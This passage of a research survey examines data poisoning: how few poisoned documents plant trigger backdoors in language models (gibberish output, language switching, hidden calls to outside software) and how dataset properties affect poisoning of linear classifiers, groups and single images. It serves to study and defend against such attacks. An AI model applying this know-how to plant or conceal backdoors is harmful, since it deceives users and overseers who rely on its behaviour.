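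Language models train on so much text that an attacker may be unable to supply even a small share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the amount of clean text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained half of these models on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

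The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times lower.

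At the standard ratio, model size and the amount of training data grow together, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution of the poisoned data. To test this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack remained about equally effective.

Their experiments with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, cover a wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In a formula fitted to the results, the required number grows as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size, so it hardly grows. The researchers warn, however, that other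 formulas would fit about as well.

A backdoor may need more poisoned examples if the behaviour it triggers is more complex. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tested whether a model with 4 billion parameters would learn to make hidden calls to outside software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The model never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this test is narrower than the one on GPT-3.5-turbo, which covered a hundredfold range.

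Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, limits its conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. How long such backdoors last is also uncertain. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the backdoors' success rate slowly declined. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on a hundred German questions with English answers cut the success rate of its language-switching backdoor to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in a smaller model.

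*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found more persistent backdoors. With 0.1% of the original training data poisoned, they survived later clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and success rose with model size. But in a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained, so this result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with so few documents would last.

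### Whether a tolerable share still exists

The earlier proofs give a tolerable share of poison because clean examples counteract poisoned ones, so more clean data can offset more poison. This also holds for a backdoor if the clean data vary along the trigger. In the linear model that Seddik and Seddik solved, an attacker with a fixed trigger must poison a fixed share of the data, so ten times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison. But as the clean data's variation along the trigger shrinks towards zero, so does the required share. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text is close to this extreme. The model learns nothing from clean documents about what should follow the phrase, so the attacker only has to supply enough examples for it to learn the backdoor as a second task.

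A penalty on large weights can make the poisoned share matter again. In the two-feature example, adding λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the average loss gives a triggered positive input a score of 1 − η*t*²/λ, as long as this stays above −1. The backdoor then works only if η exceeds λ/*t*², which is 0.1% when λ = 0.001 and *t* = 1. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance between the classes, unless that distance is tiny. The language-model results suggest that ordinary training provides little protection of this kind.

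The simple example does not capture how later clean training affects a backdoor in a neural network. In a linear model, clean data without the trigger can never change *w*₂ unless there is a penalty. A neural network uses the same weights for both the trigger and ordinary text, so further training can weaken the backdoor even if the trigger never appears. Examples that discourage the unwanted output, such as English answers to German questions, seem to do this faster than general text.

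This is consistent with the guarantees for overall accuracy, which only cover inputs from the clean distribution. The dense pancake condition can hold perfectly for data that are constant along the trigger direction, but it guarantees nothing about inputs that contain the trigger.

Some defences could still work even though the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. The victim could split the data into 501 parts, train a separate model on each and have the models vote, which could withstand 250 poisoned documents if the unaffected models agreed. With more data the victim could use more parts, in line with the lethal dose conjecture. For the largest model in the 2025 study, though, each of the 501 parts would hold only about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset that Souly and colleagues used.

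## Experiments that compare datasets

In theory, one dataset may resist indiscriminate poisoning better than another because its classes lie further apart relative to their spread, or because the attacker has less room to insert extreme points. To test both explanations on real data, Suya and colleagues trained linear support vector machines and logistic regression on seven datasets, with no defence, after adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training set.

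### Seven datasets and four attacks

Suya and colleagues used four of the strongest known attacks on linear models. The Influence attack moves poisoned points in small steps, estimating how each step would change the trained model and its test loss. The other attacks start from a target model that makes many mistakes and look for poison that steers training towards it. The KKT attack solves for points that make the target's weights a minimum of the training loss. The Model-Targeted attack adds one point at a time, choosing the point that the current model fits worst compared with the target. The Min-Max attack is based on Steinhardt and colleagues' bound and adds admissible points with a large loss. Suya and colleagues got their targets by training models with error rates from 5% to 70% on data with flipped labels, and kept the most damaging result.

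On any one dataset the four attacks mostly did similar damage. Between datasets, the damage from the best attack varied more than tenfold.

To explain the variation, Suya and colleagues divided the separation between the classes by their spread, and separately by the width of the constraint set. They measured all three quantities along the direction of the clean model's weights. A dataset with a high value of either ratio should be robust. The constraint set limits each feature separately, for instance to pixel values between 0 and 1 or the range that occurs in the data. The table gives their results for the support vector machine.

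| Dataset | Rise in error (points) | Clean error | Separation / spread | Separation / constraint width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 2.4 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits, 6 or 9 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 3.2 | 21.5% | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 6.6 | 4.3% | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 7.9 | 0.8% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 31.9 | 2.9% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
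| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 0.2% | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The results broadly fit the theory. Logistic regression shows a similar pattern, with rises from 1.8 points on ones and sevens to 33.1 on Enron. Suya and colleagues also list IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, with a rise of 19.1 points and ratios of 2.57 and 0.002. Because the attacks ran too slowly on IMDB, the researchers took that rise from an earlier paper whose victim used a filter, so it is hard to compare with the rises on the other datasets.

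The figure for Dogfish is uncertain. The attacker could see the test set, and Dogfish has few photographs but many features, so the poison was tuned to the test photographs. The error on them reached 31.8%, compared with 6.5% on the training photographs. Suya and colleagues therefore based their figure on both sets. The error on new photographs probably lies between the two, since the model trained on one set and the attacker tuned the poison to the other. If it is close to 31.8%, Dogfish is about as vulnerable as Enron, even though its classes are well separated.

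### Filtered Enron and Adult

Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean classifier's boundary. This cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2%, the lowest of the seven, but the best attack did slightly more damage than before. A task can therefore have almost no errors and still be among the easiest to poison. Clearing a strip around the boundary didn't change where most of the data lay, much as deleting the two strays in Task A raised the margin but left the other points in place.

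The Enron classifier is 99.8% accurate even though the separation between the classes is only 1.18 times the spread. If the scores were Gaussian with the boundary halfway between the classes, that ratio would imply an error of about 28%. The scores must therefore be very lopsided, probably with many emails just beyond the boundary and a few very far out. The emails near the boundary are classified correctly, but a small shift is enough to misclassify them.

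Adult is the opposite case. The clean classifier gets more than a fifth of the records wrong, yet poisoning adds only 3.2 points. (This is an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't rule out much greater damage to particular groups of people.)

Adult fits the explanation only because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios using just the test points that the clean model classifies correctly. When all test points are included, Adult's separation falls from 9.65 times the spread to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, while the other datasets change much less. They argue that the correctly classified points are the relevant ones, because a point that the model already gets wrong can't add to the rise in error.

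Keeping only the correctly classified points is reasonable, but it pushes the classes apart in any dataset. If the scores follow a Gaussian centred on the boundary and each label is decided by a coin toss, there is nothing to learn. Yet the correctly classified half of the data has a separation of 2.65 times its spread, more than twice the ratio for Enron.

Poisoning can hardly raise the error on a task where the classifier barely beats chance, so such a task is robust in one sense. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) includes a real example, a classifier that predicted whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall and was right 51.2% of the time. Even with poison equal to 20% of the clean data, it lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on average. That doesn't make it secure, because it had little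 accuracy to lose. The classifier for the Adult dataset is right 78.5% of the time and has much more to lose, so the small rise in its error is more informative.

The selection also works less well for logistic regression. With that model, Adult's separation on correctly classified points is 4.62 times the spread, compared with 5.03 for Dogfish, yet Adult's error rises less, by 2.5 points compared with 6.8.

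Even without the selection, the ratio of separation to constraint width, computed on all test points, ranks the seven datasets correctly by damage for both learners, apart from ties. The ratio of separation to spread, also computed on all points, ranks them correctly by final error. With so few datasets, some of this may be luck, but it suggests a simpler reading of Adult, in which heavy overlap between the classes explains the high error before and after the attack, and the attacker has little room to increase it.

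### Changing the data and the constraint set

A correlation across seven datasets can't show that either property causes robustness, especially since three are pairs of digits from one collection and two are versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues therefore took one task, distinguishing ones from sevens, and altered it in two ways.

In the first experiment, poisoned images could have pixel values above the normal maximum of 1. Real images cannot have such values, but allowing them widens the constraint set without changing the clean data. In the second experiment, copies of the 3% of correctly classified images closest to the boundary replaced images far from it, in both the training and the test data.

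| Change | Clean error | Separation / spread | Separation / constraint width | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Pixel values up to 2 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| Pixel values up to 5 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| Pixel values up to 10 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.02 | 15.6 |
| 3% of images replaced | 1.0% | 5.78 | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| 12% replaced | 1.0% | 5.02 | 0.17 | 6.2 |
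| 30% replaced | 1.1% | 4.55 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

Only the constraint set changed in the upper rows, so they are good evidence that it matters in its own right. The lower rows are harder to interpret because both ratios fall together, and Suya and colleagues say they could not hold the second one fixed. Doubling the pixel range and replacing 30% of the images both bring the second ratio to 0.12, but the damage rises by 3.6 points in the first case and 8.1 in the second. Most of the extra damage in the last row therefore probably comes from the images near the boundary. The clean error barely moved, which is another sign that it is a poor guide to vulnerability.

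The altered tasks also resemble some of the real ones. With 30% of the images replaced, ones and sevens have about the same ratios as fours and nines, and a similar rise (8.1 points compared with 6.6). With pixel values up to 5, ones and sevens match Dogfish's second ratio and almost exactly match its rise, though Dogfish's figure is uncertain.

One problem with the second ratio is that it mixes separation with the attacker's room for manoeuvre. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels the separation and leaves the width of the constraint set in standard deviations. This width is between 27 and 32 for the three pairs of digits and Adult, and roughly 100 or more for Dogfish and Enron. The attacker therefore has about as much room with fours and nines as with ones and sevens, so the greater vulnerability of fours and nines must come mainly from their smaller separation.

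Enron's vulnerability also has more to do with the separation than with the width of the constraint set. Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters from the earlier section, which remove points too far from the class averages. This raised the ratio of separation to constraint width from 0.01 to 0.11, while the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The constraint set was now only about 11 standard deviations wide, narrower than for any of the digits, but poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. That is a rise of 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without the filters. They present this as support for their explanation, and the damage did fall as it predicts, but only by a fifth when the ratio had risen elevenfold.

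The same filters did more for data with well-separated classes. They cut the damage on Dogfish by about half. For ones and sevens with 10% poison, they cut the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0, but they also raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. A filter seems to work best when the classes are far apart, as the bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues also suggested.

### Better features

A victim usually can't move the classes apart in the raw data, but can represent the data with different features. Many practitioners freeze a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and train only a linear classifier on its output. If the network's features separate the classes well, the linear classifier should be harder to poison.

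Suya and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and ships. They took features from LeNet, a small early image network, and ResNet-18, a deeper one, at different stages of training. Poisoned points could take any feature values within the range of the clean data. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio.

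These networks had already trained on the truck and ship photographs with clean labels, which makes the test rather generous. When Suya and colleagues left the two classes out of this training, the correlation was −0.66 for separation over spread and −0.90 for separation over constraint width. The damage still fell steadily as ResNet-18 trained for longer. But the experiment used only a few networks, and the two ratios mostly improved together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

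Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, got less encouraging results on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their feature extractors had learned from unlabeled images, one from CIFAR-10 itself and the others from different images. The attacker again added 3% poison. The table shows how many points of accuracy the linear classifier lost under three versions of the attack.

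| Feature extractor | Clean accuracy | Any pixel values allowed | Images kept close to real ones | Poison inserted directly as features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 29.5 | 2.5 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 93.0% | 39.4 | 4.4 | 43.0 |
| Vision transformer, trained on other images | 98.9% | 40.1 | 4.3 | 46.5 |

The extractors with higher clean accuracy lost more accuracy. Lu and colleagues think the shift from one kind of image to another may make transferred features easier to poison. They also aim their attacks at a particular bad model, which they create by changing the clean weights by a fixed amount. The attacks in the last column almost reach it, so part of the difference between the rows may reflect how bad each target was.

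The limits on what the attacker could insert made a much larger difference than the victim's choice of extractor. With no limit on pixel values, the poisoned images for ResNet-18 were about a hundred times brighter than real ones and looked like noise, so a victim could easily discard them. When the attacker had to stay close to real photographs, the drop in accuracy shrank to a few points. A more careful attack, which first finds harmful features and then searches for realistic images that produce them, lowered accuracy by between 6.3 and 7.2 points for all three extractors after any obviously abnormal images were removed.

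For ResNet-18, the harmful features were only slightly larger than the features of clean images, so a filter on the range of each feature would do little against someone who could insert features directly. But the attacker couldn't find realistic photographs that produced these features. In practice the frozen network protects the victim by limiting which features an image can have.

Good features also help against an attacker who slightly alters every training image. Such an attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained from scratch by about 75 points. A linear classifier on frozen features lost less than 8 points, because a frozen network can't learn the shortcut created by the alterations as a new feature.

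For text, the answer depends on how one measures robustness. Gupta and colleagues compared word counts with features from BERT, a pretrained language model, on five kinds of text. Their upper bound on the number of label flips needed to change a prediction was lower with BERT features for four of the five, which would mean that the better features are more vulnerable. But the sets of flips found with IP-Relabel were larger with BERT for four of the five. For the film-review sentences in SST, these sets grew from 67 flips to 248 on average, while the upper bound fell from 1,758 to 1,142. Since the upper bound also counts examples that the attacker needn't flip, features that fit the data better can lower it without making an attack easier. IP-Relabel is probably the better measure here, although it failed to find a set of flips for some predictions.

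### Other learners and stronger attacks

Suya and colleagues also applied their ratios to tasks with more than two classes. They computed the ratios for each pair of classes and kept the lowest, since an attacker can target the weakest pair. On all ten handwritten digits, 3% poisoned data raised the error of logistic regression from 7.7% to 30.6%, far more than for any single pair they tested. The lowest separation was 1.15 times the spread, about the same as Enron's.

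For neural networks, they treated everything before the last layer as a fixed feature extractor and computed the ratios on its output. With similar small networks, the ratios correctly ranked the handwritten digits as easier to protect than CIFAR-10, as attacks raised the error by 1.1 points on the digits and 4.3 on CIFAR-10. The ranking was wrong when they used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the small network on the digits. CIFAR-10 had the higher ratios (6.36 and 0.24, against 4.58 and 0.10), but its error rose by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the digits. The ratios may therefore help to compare datasets under one kind of learner, but they can't yet be used to compare different learners.

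The two figures for the digits, 1.1 and 9.6 points, come from the same type of network with the same clean error and the same amount of poison, and only the attack differs. The larger figure comes from the gradient-cancelling attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2023, which may have gained some of its strength from pixel values outside the normal range. The older attack alone would have made the digits look robust. Conclusions about linear models are safer, because four different attacks gave similar results on them.

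The choice of learner can change which of two datasets suffers more from random label flips. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared handwritten digits with Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format. With 20% of the labels wrong, a support vector machine lost 5.0 points on the digits and 6.0 on the clothes, while logistic regression lost 7.1 and 5.0. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point on either. These are single runs with 2,000 test images, so differences of a point or two don't mean much, but the contrast between the forest and the linear models is clearer.

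### Eight more datasets

Costa and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, using eight datasets and a different attack. They fixed the labels of the poisoned examples, half in each class, and adjusted the inputs to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data, keeping each feature within its range in the clean data. They repeated the experiment on five random splits. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for poison equal to 5%, 10% and 20% of the clean training set.

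| Dataset | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share index, up or down | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Breast tumours | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Glass fragments | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Banknotes, real or forged | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Spambase (emails) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The variation between datasets is about as wide as in the earlier experiments. A spam filter again loses the most accuracy at 5% and 10% poison, though the banknote classifier loses slightly more at 20%. The spam filter's weakness may come from how people turn emails into numbers. Most emails use few of the possible words, but if the only limits are on individual features, an attacker can set every word to its maximum at once, much as the dictionary attack did with SpamBayes. Costa and colleagues likewise suggest that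 such limits permit combinations of features that never occur in clean data.

The datasets' order of vulnerability depends on the amount of poison. The glass fragments look as safe as the breast tumours at 5% but lose more than three times as much accuracy at 10%. Comparisons at a single rate, such as the 3% in Suya and colleagues' main table, can miss such jumps. Accuracy on Spambase hardly changes after 5%, probably because it could not fall much further. At 10%, the poisoned Spambase classifier's predictions were almost unrelated to the true labels.

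Costa and colleagues suggest possible explanations, including how far clean examples are from the decision boundary and how easily poisoned data can change the model's weights. They did not measure any of these, and they say that their results do not establish a general rule. Their attacks may also be weaker than the best possible ones, because the search can stop at a local optimum.

The datasets also differ in size, which further complicates the comparison. Costa and colleagues used the same penalty on large weights for every dataset but summed the loss over all the examples, so the penalty counts for about twenty times as much per example on the glass fragments (64 clean training examples) as on Spambase (about 1,380). A stronger penalty could make a classifier harder or easier to move, whatever the distance between the classes. Costa and colleagues have published their code, so it should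 be fairly easy to equalise the penalty, compute both of Suya and colleagues' ratios on these datasets and see whether the ratios predict the damage.

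## Experiments on groups and single examples within a dataset

The overall error on the Adult census records rose little under attack, but some groups within the data are much easier to attack than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an interactive article by Evan Rose, Fnu Suya and David Evans, includes attacks on two groups that the clean classifier labels perfectly. Causing the classifier to mislabel at least half of the low-income divorced craft and repair workers took 281 poisoned records, about 1.8% of the clean training set. An attack on low earners who had never married took 1,490.

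In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced poisoning attacks on groups and found that accuracy fell far more for some groups than for others. Among ten groups in the Adult dataset, the loss differed by as much as 44 percentage points. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) ran stronger attacks on thousands of groups to try to explain these differences.

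### Attacks on 12,317 groups

Rose and colleagues began with artificial datasets with two features, so they could plot every attack. Each dataset consisted of two Gaussian clouds of points, one per class. They used 13 distances between the clouds and 11 levels of label noise, from none to completely random labels. They generated ten datasets for each combination, or 1,430 in all, and trained a linear support vector machine on each.

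A clustering algorithm then divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the negative examples in each cluster formed a group. The researchers set aside 9,591 groups because the clean classifier already misclassified at least half of each one, leaving 12,317 to attack. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest ratio of poisoned to clean examples that made the classifier misclassify at least half the group. When they had required it to misclassify the whole group, a few outliers often determined the result.

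They used the Model-Targeted attack from the previous section, which steers training towards a chosen bad model. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends heavily on which model is chosen. For one group, the attack needed 87 with a target that did little harm to performance on the rest of the data, and 647 with a target that did more. The researchers therefore tried targets with a range of error rates on each group, repeated the attack with the resulting models as new targets, and kept the successful attack that used the fewest poisoned examples. They also ran the KKT attack, but it never needed fewer examples.

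On average, groups were harder to attack when the classes were farther apart and easier to attack when the labels were noisier. In one poorly separated dataset, attacking the hardest group took only 70 poisoned examples for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the groups ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. Every group in the second dataset was therefore harder to attack than any in the first, but separation protected the groups unevenly, with the hardest needing about seven times as much poison as the easiest.

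An inaccurate classifier isn't always easy to attack. In one dataset with completely random labels, the training set had 1,037 negative examples and 963 positive ones, and the clean classifier labelled everything negative. Such a small majority is easy to overturn, but according to the interactive article, an attack could be much harder if one class were far more common than the other.

### Resistance from the rest of the data

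A group's position among the other examples can matter more than its distance from the boundary. Suppose 1,000 negative examples lie in a row parallel to the boundary, in ten groups of 100 with the same accuracy and loss. A straight boundary can cut off either end of the row but can't cut out only the middle. An attacker can therefore get the first group misclassified without affecting the others. To get the fifth group misclassified, the attacker must also get at least 400 other examples misclassified, all of which make the change harder to achieve.

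Rose and colleagues measure this resistance by the loss difference. They train a pool of candidate models on flipped labels and keep those that misclassify at least half the group. From these, they take the model with the lowest loss on the clean training set and subtract the clean model's loss.

The loss difference matters because training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned examples together. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same data. Any extra loss on the clean examples must therefore be offset by a lower loss on the poison, which gives

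number of poisoned examples ≥ (extra loss on the clean data) / (largest saving on one admissible example).

If misclassifying a group adds 300 to the clean loss, and switching from the clean model to the new one lowers the loss on any admissible example by at most 3, the attacker needs at least 300/3 = 100 poisoned examples. The numerator measures the clean data's resistance to the attack, and the denominator depends on which poisoned examples the constraint set allows.

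Across the artificial datasets, the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. The group's accuracy, its loss under the clean model and its size did not, at least individually. In one dataset, two groups were similar in size, about equally far from the boundary and classified perfectly by the clean model, but one took twice as many poisoned examples as the other. The interactive article's drawings show the same pattern. Groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack, while one in the middle took more than 800 poisoned examples.

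The correlation may be strong partly because Rose and colleagues drew their candidate models from the same pool as the attack's targets. For each target, the attack also yields a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to produce that model exactly. In most cases, the number of examples used was close to the lowest of these bounds. An attack that used far fewer examples would therefore probably have to target a model outside the pool.

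The choice of groups also made accuracy look less useful than it is. The researchers excluded the 44% of groups that the clean classifier already got mostly wrong. These groups need no poison, so low accuracy does identify the most extreme cases, although it doesn't help to rank the rest.

### Groups in the census data

The Adult dataset is a more realistic test, with 15,682 training records and 57 features. Rose and colleagues defined groups by up to three attributes, such as occupation and education, and included only people who earned at most $50,000 a year. After they removed the groups that the model already mostly misclassified, 2,736 remained. Again, the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty and the other three measures did not.

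The researchers also looked for an explanation in the attributes that describe each group. They calculated the share of high earners among everyone with those attributes, and compared groups of similar size that the clean classifier got entirely right. Groups with a higher share tended to be easier to attack. This makes sense because those high earners already pull the classifier towards the label the attacker wants.

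But the difficulty of the attack still varied widely among groups with about the same share of high earners. For women in clerical jobs, the attack required 7% poison if the census listed them as "not in family" and only 2% if it listed them as "unmarried". The two groups were similar in size, and the clean classifier made no mistakes on either. A defender who knew only these facts could not have told which group needed more protection.

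### A score for single photographs

Xu and colleagues studied attacks on single test images, mostly against neural networks. The first version of their paper, *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), starts from the idea that a support vector machine's prediction should be easy to change if the example lies near the boundary. They considered distance from the boundary inadequate for neural networks and proposed a score based on the whole course of training.

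The score, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct predictions for a test image over many training runs and epochs (passes through the training data). For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights and recorded its prediction after each of 40 epochs. An image classified correctly in 3,600 of these 4,000 predictions scores 0.9. They expected images with high scores to be hard to poison.

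Their main attack, gradient matching, slightly changes 1% of the training images and leaves the labels correct. The attacker picks a wrong label for the target image, then designs the changes so that training on the altered images moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the target with that label. The attack succeeds only if the network gives the target that label.

The researchers first attacked 100 images of planes, trying to make the network misclassify them as each of the nine other classes, and retrained the network eight times per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

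They then selected the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring images and 94% on the low-scoring ones. For three individual images of cars with scores of 0.999, 0.68 and 0.03, it succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time.

Some low-scoring images are poor evidence of vulnerability because a clean network already misclassifies them. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean network predicted the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded these cases when they compared wrong classes with one another, but they don't report excluding them from the 47% and 94% figures.

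A smaller test largely avoids this problem. For attacks meant to make the network classify planes as birds, the researchers picked lower-scoring images that the fully trained network classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. These images had an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.996 for the high-scoring images. The attack succeeded on 91% of the lower-scoring images and 47% of the high-scoring ones. An image can therefore be vulnerable even if the fully trained network classifies it correctly with very high confidence.

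Xu and colleagues conclude that final confidence doesn't predict how hard an image is to poison. It didn't in this test, where the more vulnerable images had slightly higher confidence (99.99% compared with 99.85%). But the images were selected in a way that allowed almost no variation in confidence, so the test can't show that confidence would fail as a predictor across all images.

### Smaller and larger budgets

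The score matters more when the attacker can poison less of the training data. The next table gives the success rate of gradient matching on images of dogs, which are easy to attack when 1% of the data is poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the training set | High-scoring images | Low-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

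At 1% poison, the attack works on nearly every dog, so the score makes almost no difference. At 0.1%, the gap in attack success between high-scoring and low-scoring dogs is 40 points. Planes show a wide gap at 1% only because the attack still fails on some of them at that level.

Adding more poison didn't make up for a difficult target. In another test, with ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring images, raising the amount of poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on high-scoring images only from 64% to 73%. With 0.1% poison, the attack did about as well on low-scoring images as it did on high-scoring ones with 5%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies mostly in the target itself. The limit on how much the attacker may alter each training image could also contribute, since adding more images doesn't relax it.

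### How far the weights have to move

It may be easy to make a network misclassify an image as a bird but hard to make it misclassify the same image as a truck, which a single score can't reflect. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured a poisoning distance for each wrong class. They started from a clean network's weights and calculated the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label. The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single step against this gradient that makes the network predict the wrong class. Calculating it requires the clean weights and the image, but no training data or attack.

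They compared the easiest and hardest wrong class for each of the ten true classes. For deer, the average distance was 0.092 for the easiest class, where 99% of attacks succeeded, and 0.123 for the hardest, where 86% did. The easier class had the shorter average distance for eight of the ten true classes. The exceptions were cats, where the distances were almost equal, and horses, where the easier class had a clearly longer distance. The threshold of Lu, Kamath and Yu, computed for the weights after the step, also ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly.

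These two measures distinguished between images with similar scores better than the score itself did. The poisoning distance ignores the training data, while the threshold depends on how strongly the clean examples counteract the altered weights. The threshold is therefore more similar to the loss difference that worked for groups.

### Random targets and TinyImageNet

Comparing the steadiest images with the least steady exaggerates how well the score predicts an attack's success on an ordinary image. When Xu and colleagues picked 200 images of planes at random, the correlation between the score and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. For Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space, it was −0.51. The score accounts for about 2% of the variation in success for gradient matching and 26% for Bullseye Polytope.

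With 200 images, a correlation of −0.14 is barely distinguishable from zero. Gradient matching may have succeeded too often for a strong correlation to appear, since more than half of the earlier attacks on planes worked every time. A test with less poison would leave more variation in success to predict.

The score failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The table shows success rates with 0.05% poison for images from one class and two choices of wrong class.

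| Score of the target images | Gradient matching, first wrong class | Gradient matching, second | Bullseye Polytope, first | Bullseye Polytope, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66% | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Middle | 84% | 94% | 63% | 69% |
| Low | 25% | 53% | 34% | 75% |

In three of the four columns, the images with the lowest scores were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which makes predictions during training erratic. They also based the score on eight training runs instead of 100. Alternatively, a network whose predictions for an image are erratic may confuse it with dozens of classes without coming close to choosing the one the attacker wants.

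The experiment is also very small. All the success rates are multiples of 1/32, so each probably comes from four images and eight training runs. The result is a good reason not to rely on the score for datasets with many classes, but it is weak evidence that the relationship reverses.

### How many training examples support a prediction

Other researchers have measured fragility by counting the training examples on which a prediction depends. Ilyas, Park and colleagues, in *Datamodels* (2022), trained many networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output based on which training images were in the subset. They could then remove the most influential images and retrain to check whether the prediction changed.

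About half of 300 random test images became misclassified after 250 or fewer chosen training images were removed, and a fifth after fewer than 40 were removed. Mislabelling had a stronger effect than removal, with 35 well-chosen images (0.07% of the training set) enough to change half of the predictions. The wide variation between test images fits the lethal dose conjecture's premise that some predictions take far fewer examples to learn or overturn than others.

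In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) compared such counts with the confidence of logistic regression, a linear model, on five kinds of text. Confident predictions tended to depend on more training examples, but there were many exceptions. In one case, a classifier mistook a favourable film review for a negative one, and removing a single superficially similar review from the training set corrected the mistake.

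Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, asked the same question about changed labels, using the IP-Relabel method. For film reviews, their method selected an average of 139 labels to change, about 2% of the training set, compared with 637 examples to remove. Confidence was again an imperfect guide, since a few changed labels could overturn some very confident predictions for hate speech.

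The paper's results don't support its claim that relabelling under 2% of the data can always change a prediction. Changing the selected labels and retraining the model changed the prediction for 72% of the film reviews and 49% of the loan applications. The results on label noise are more useful. Flipping up to 30% of the training labels at random hardly reduced accuracy, but it clearly reduced the number of further changes needed to alter a prediction. Label noise can therefore make single predictions fragile before it noticeably raises the error rate, much as it made groups easier to attack in the artificial datasets.

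### Why ease predicts vulnerability for images but not for groups

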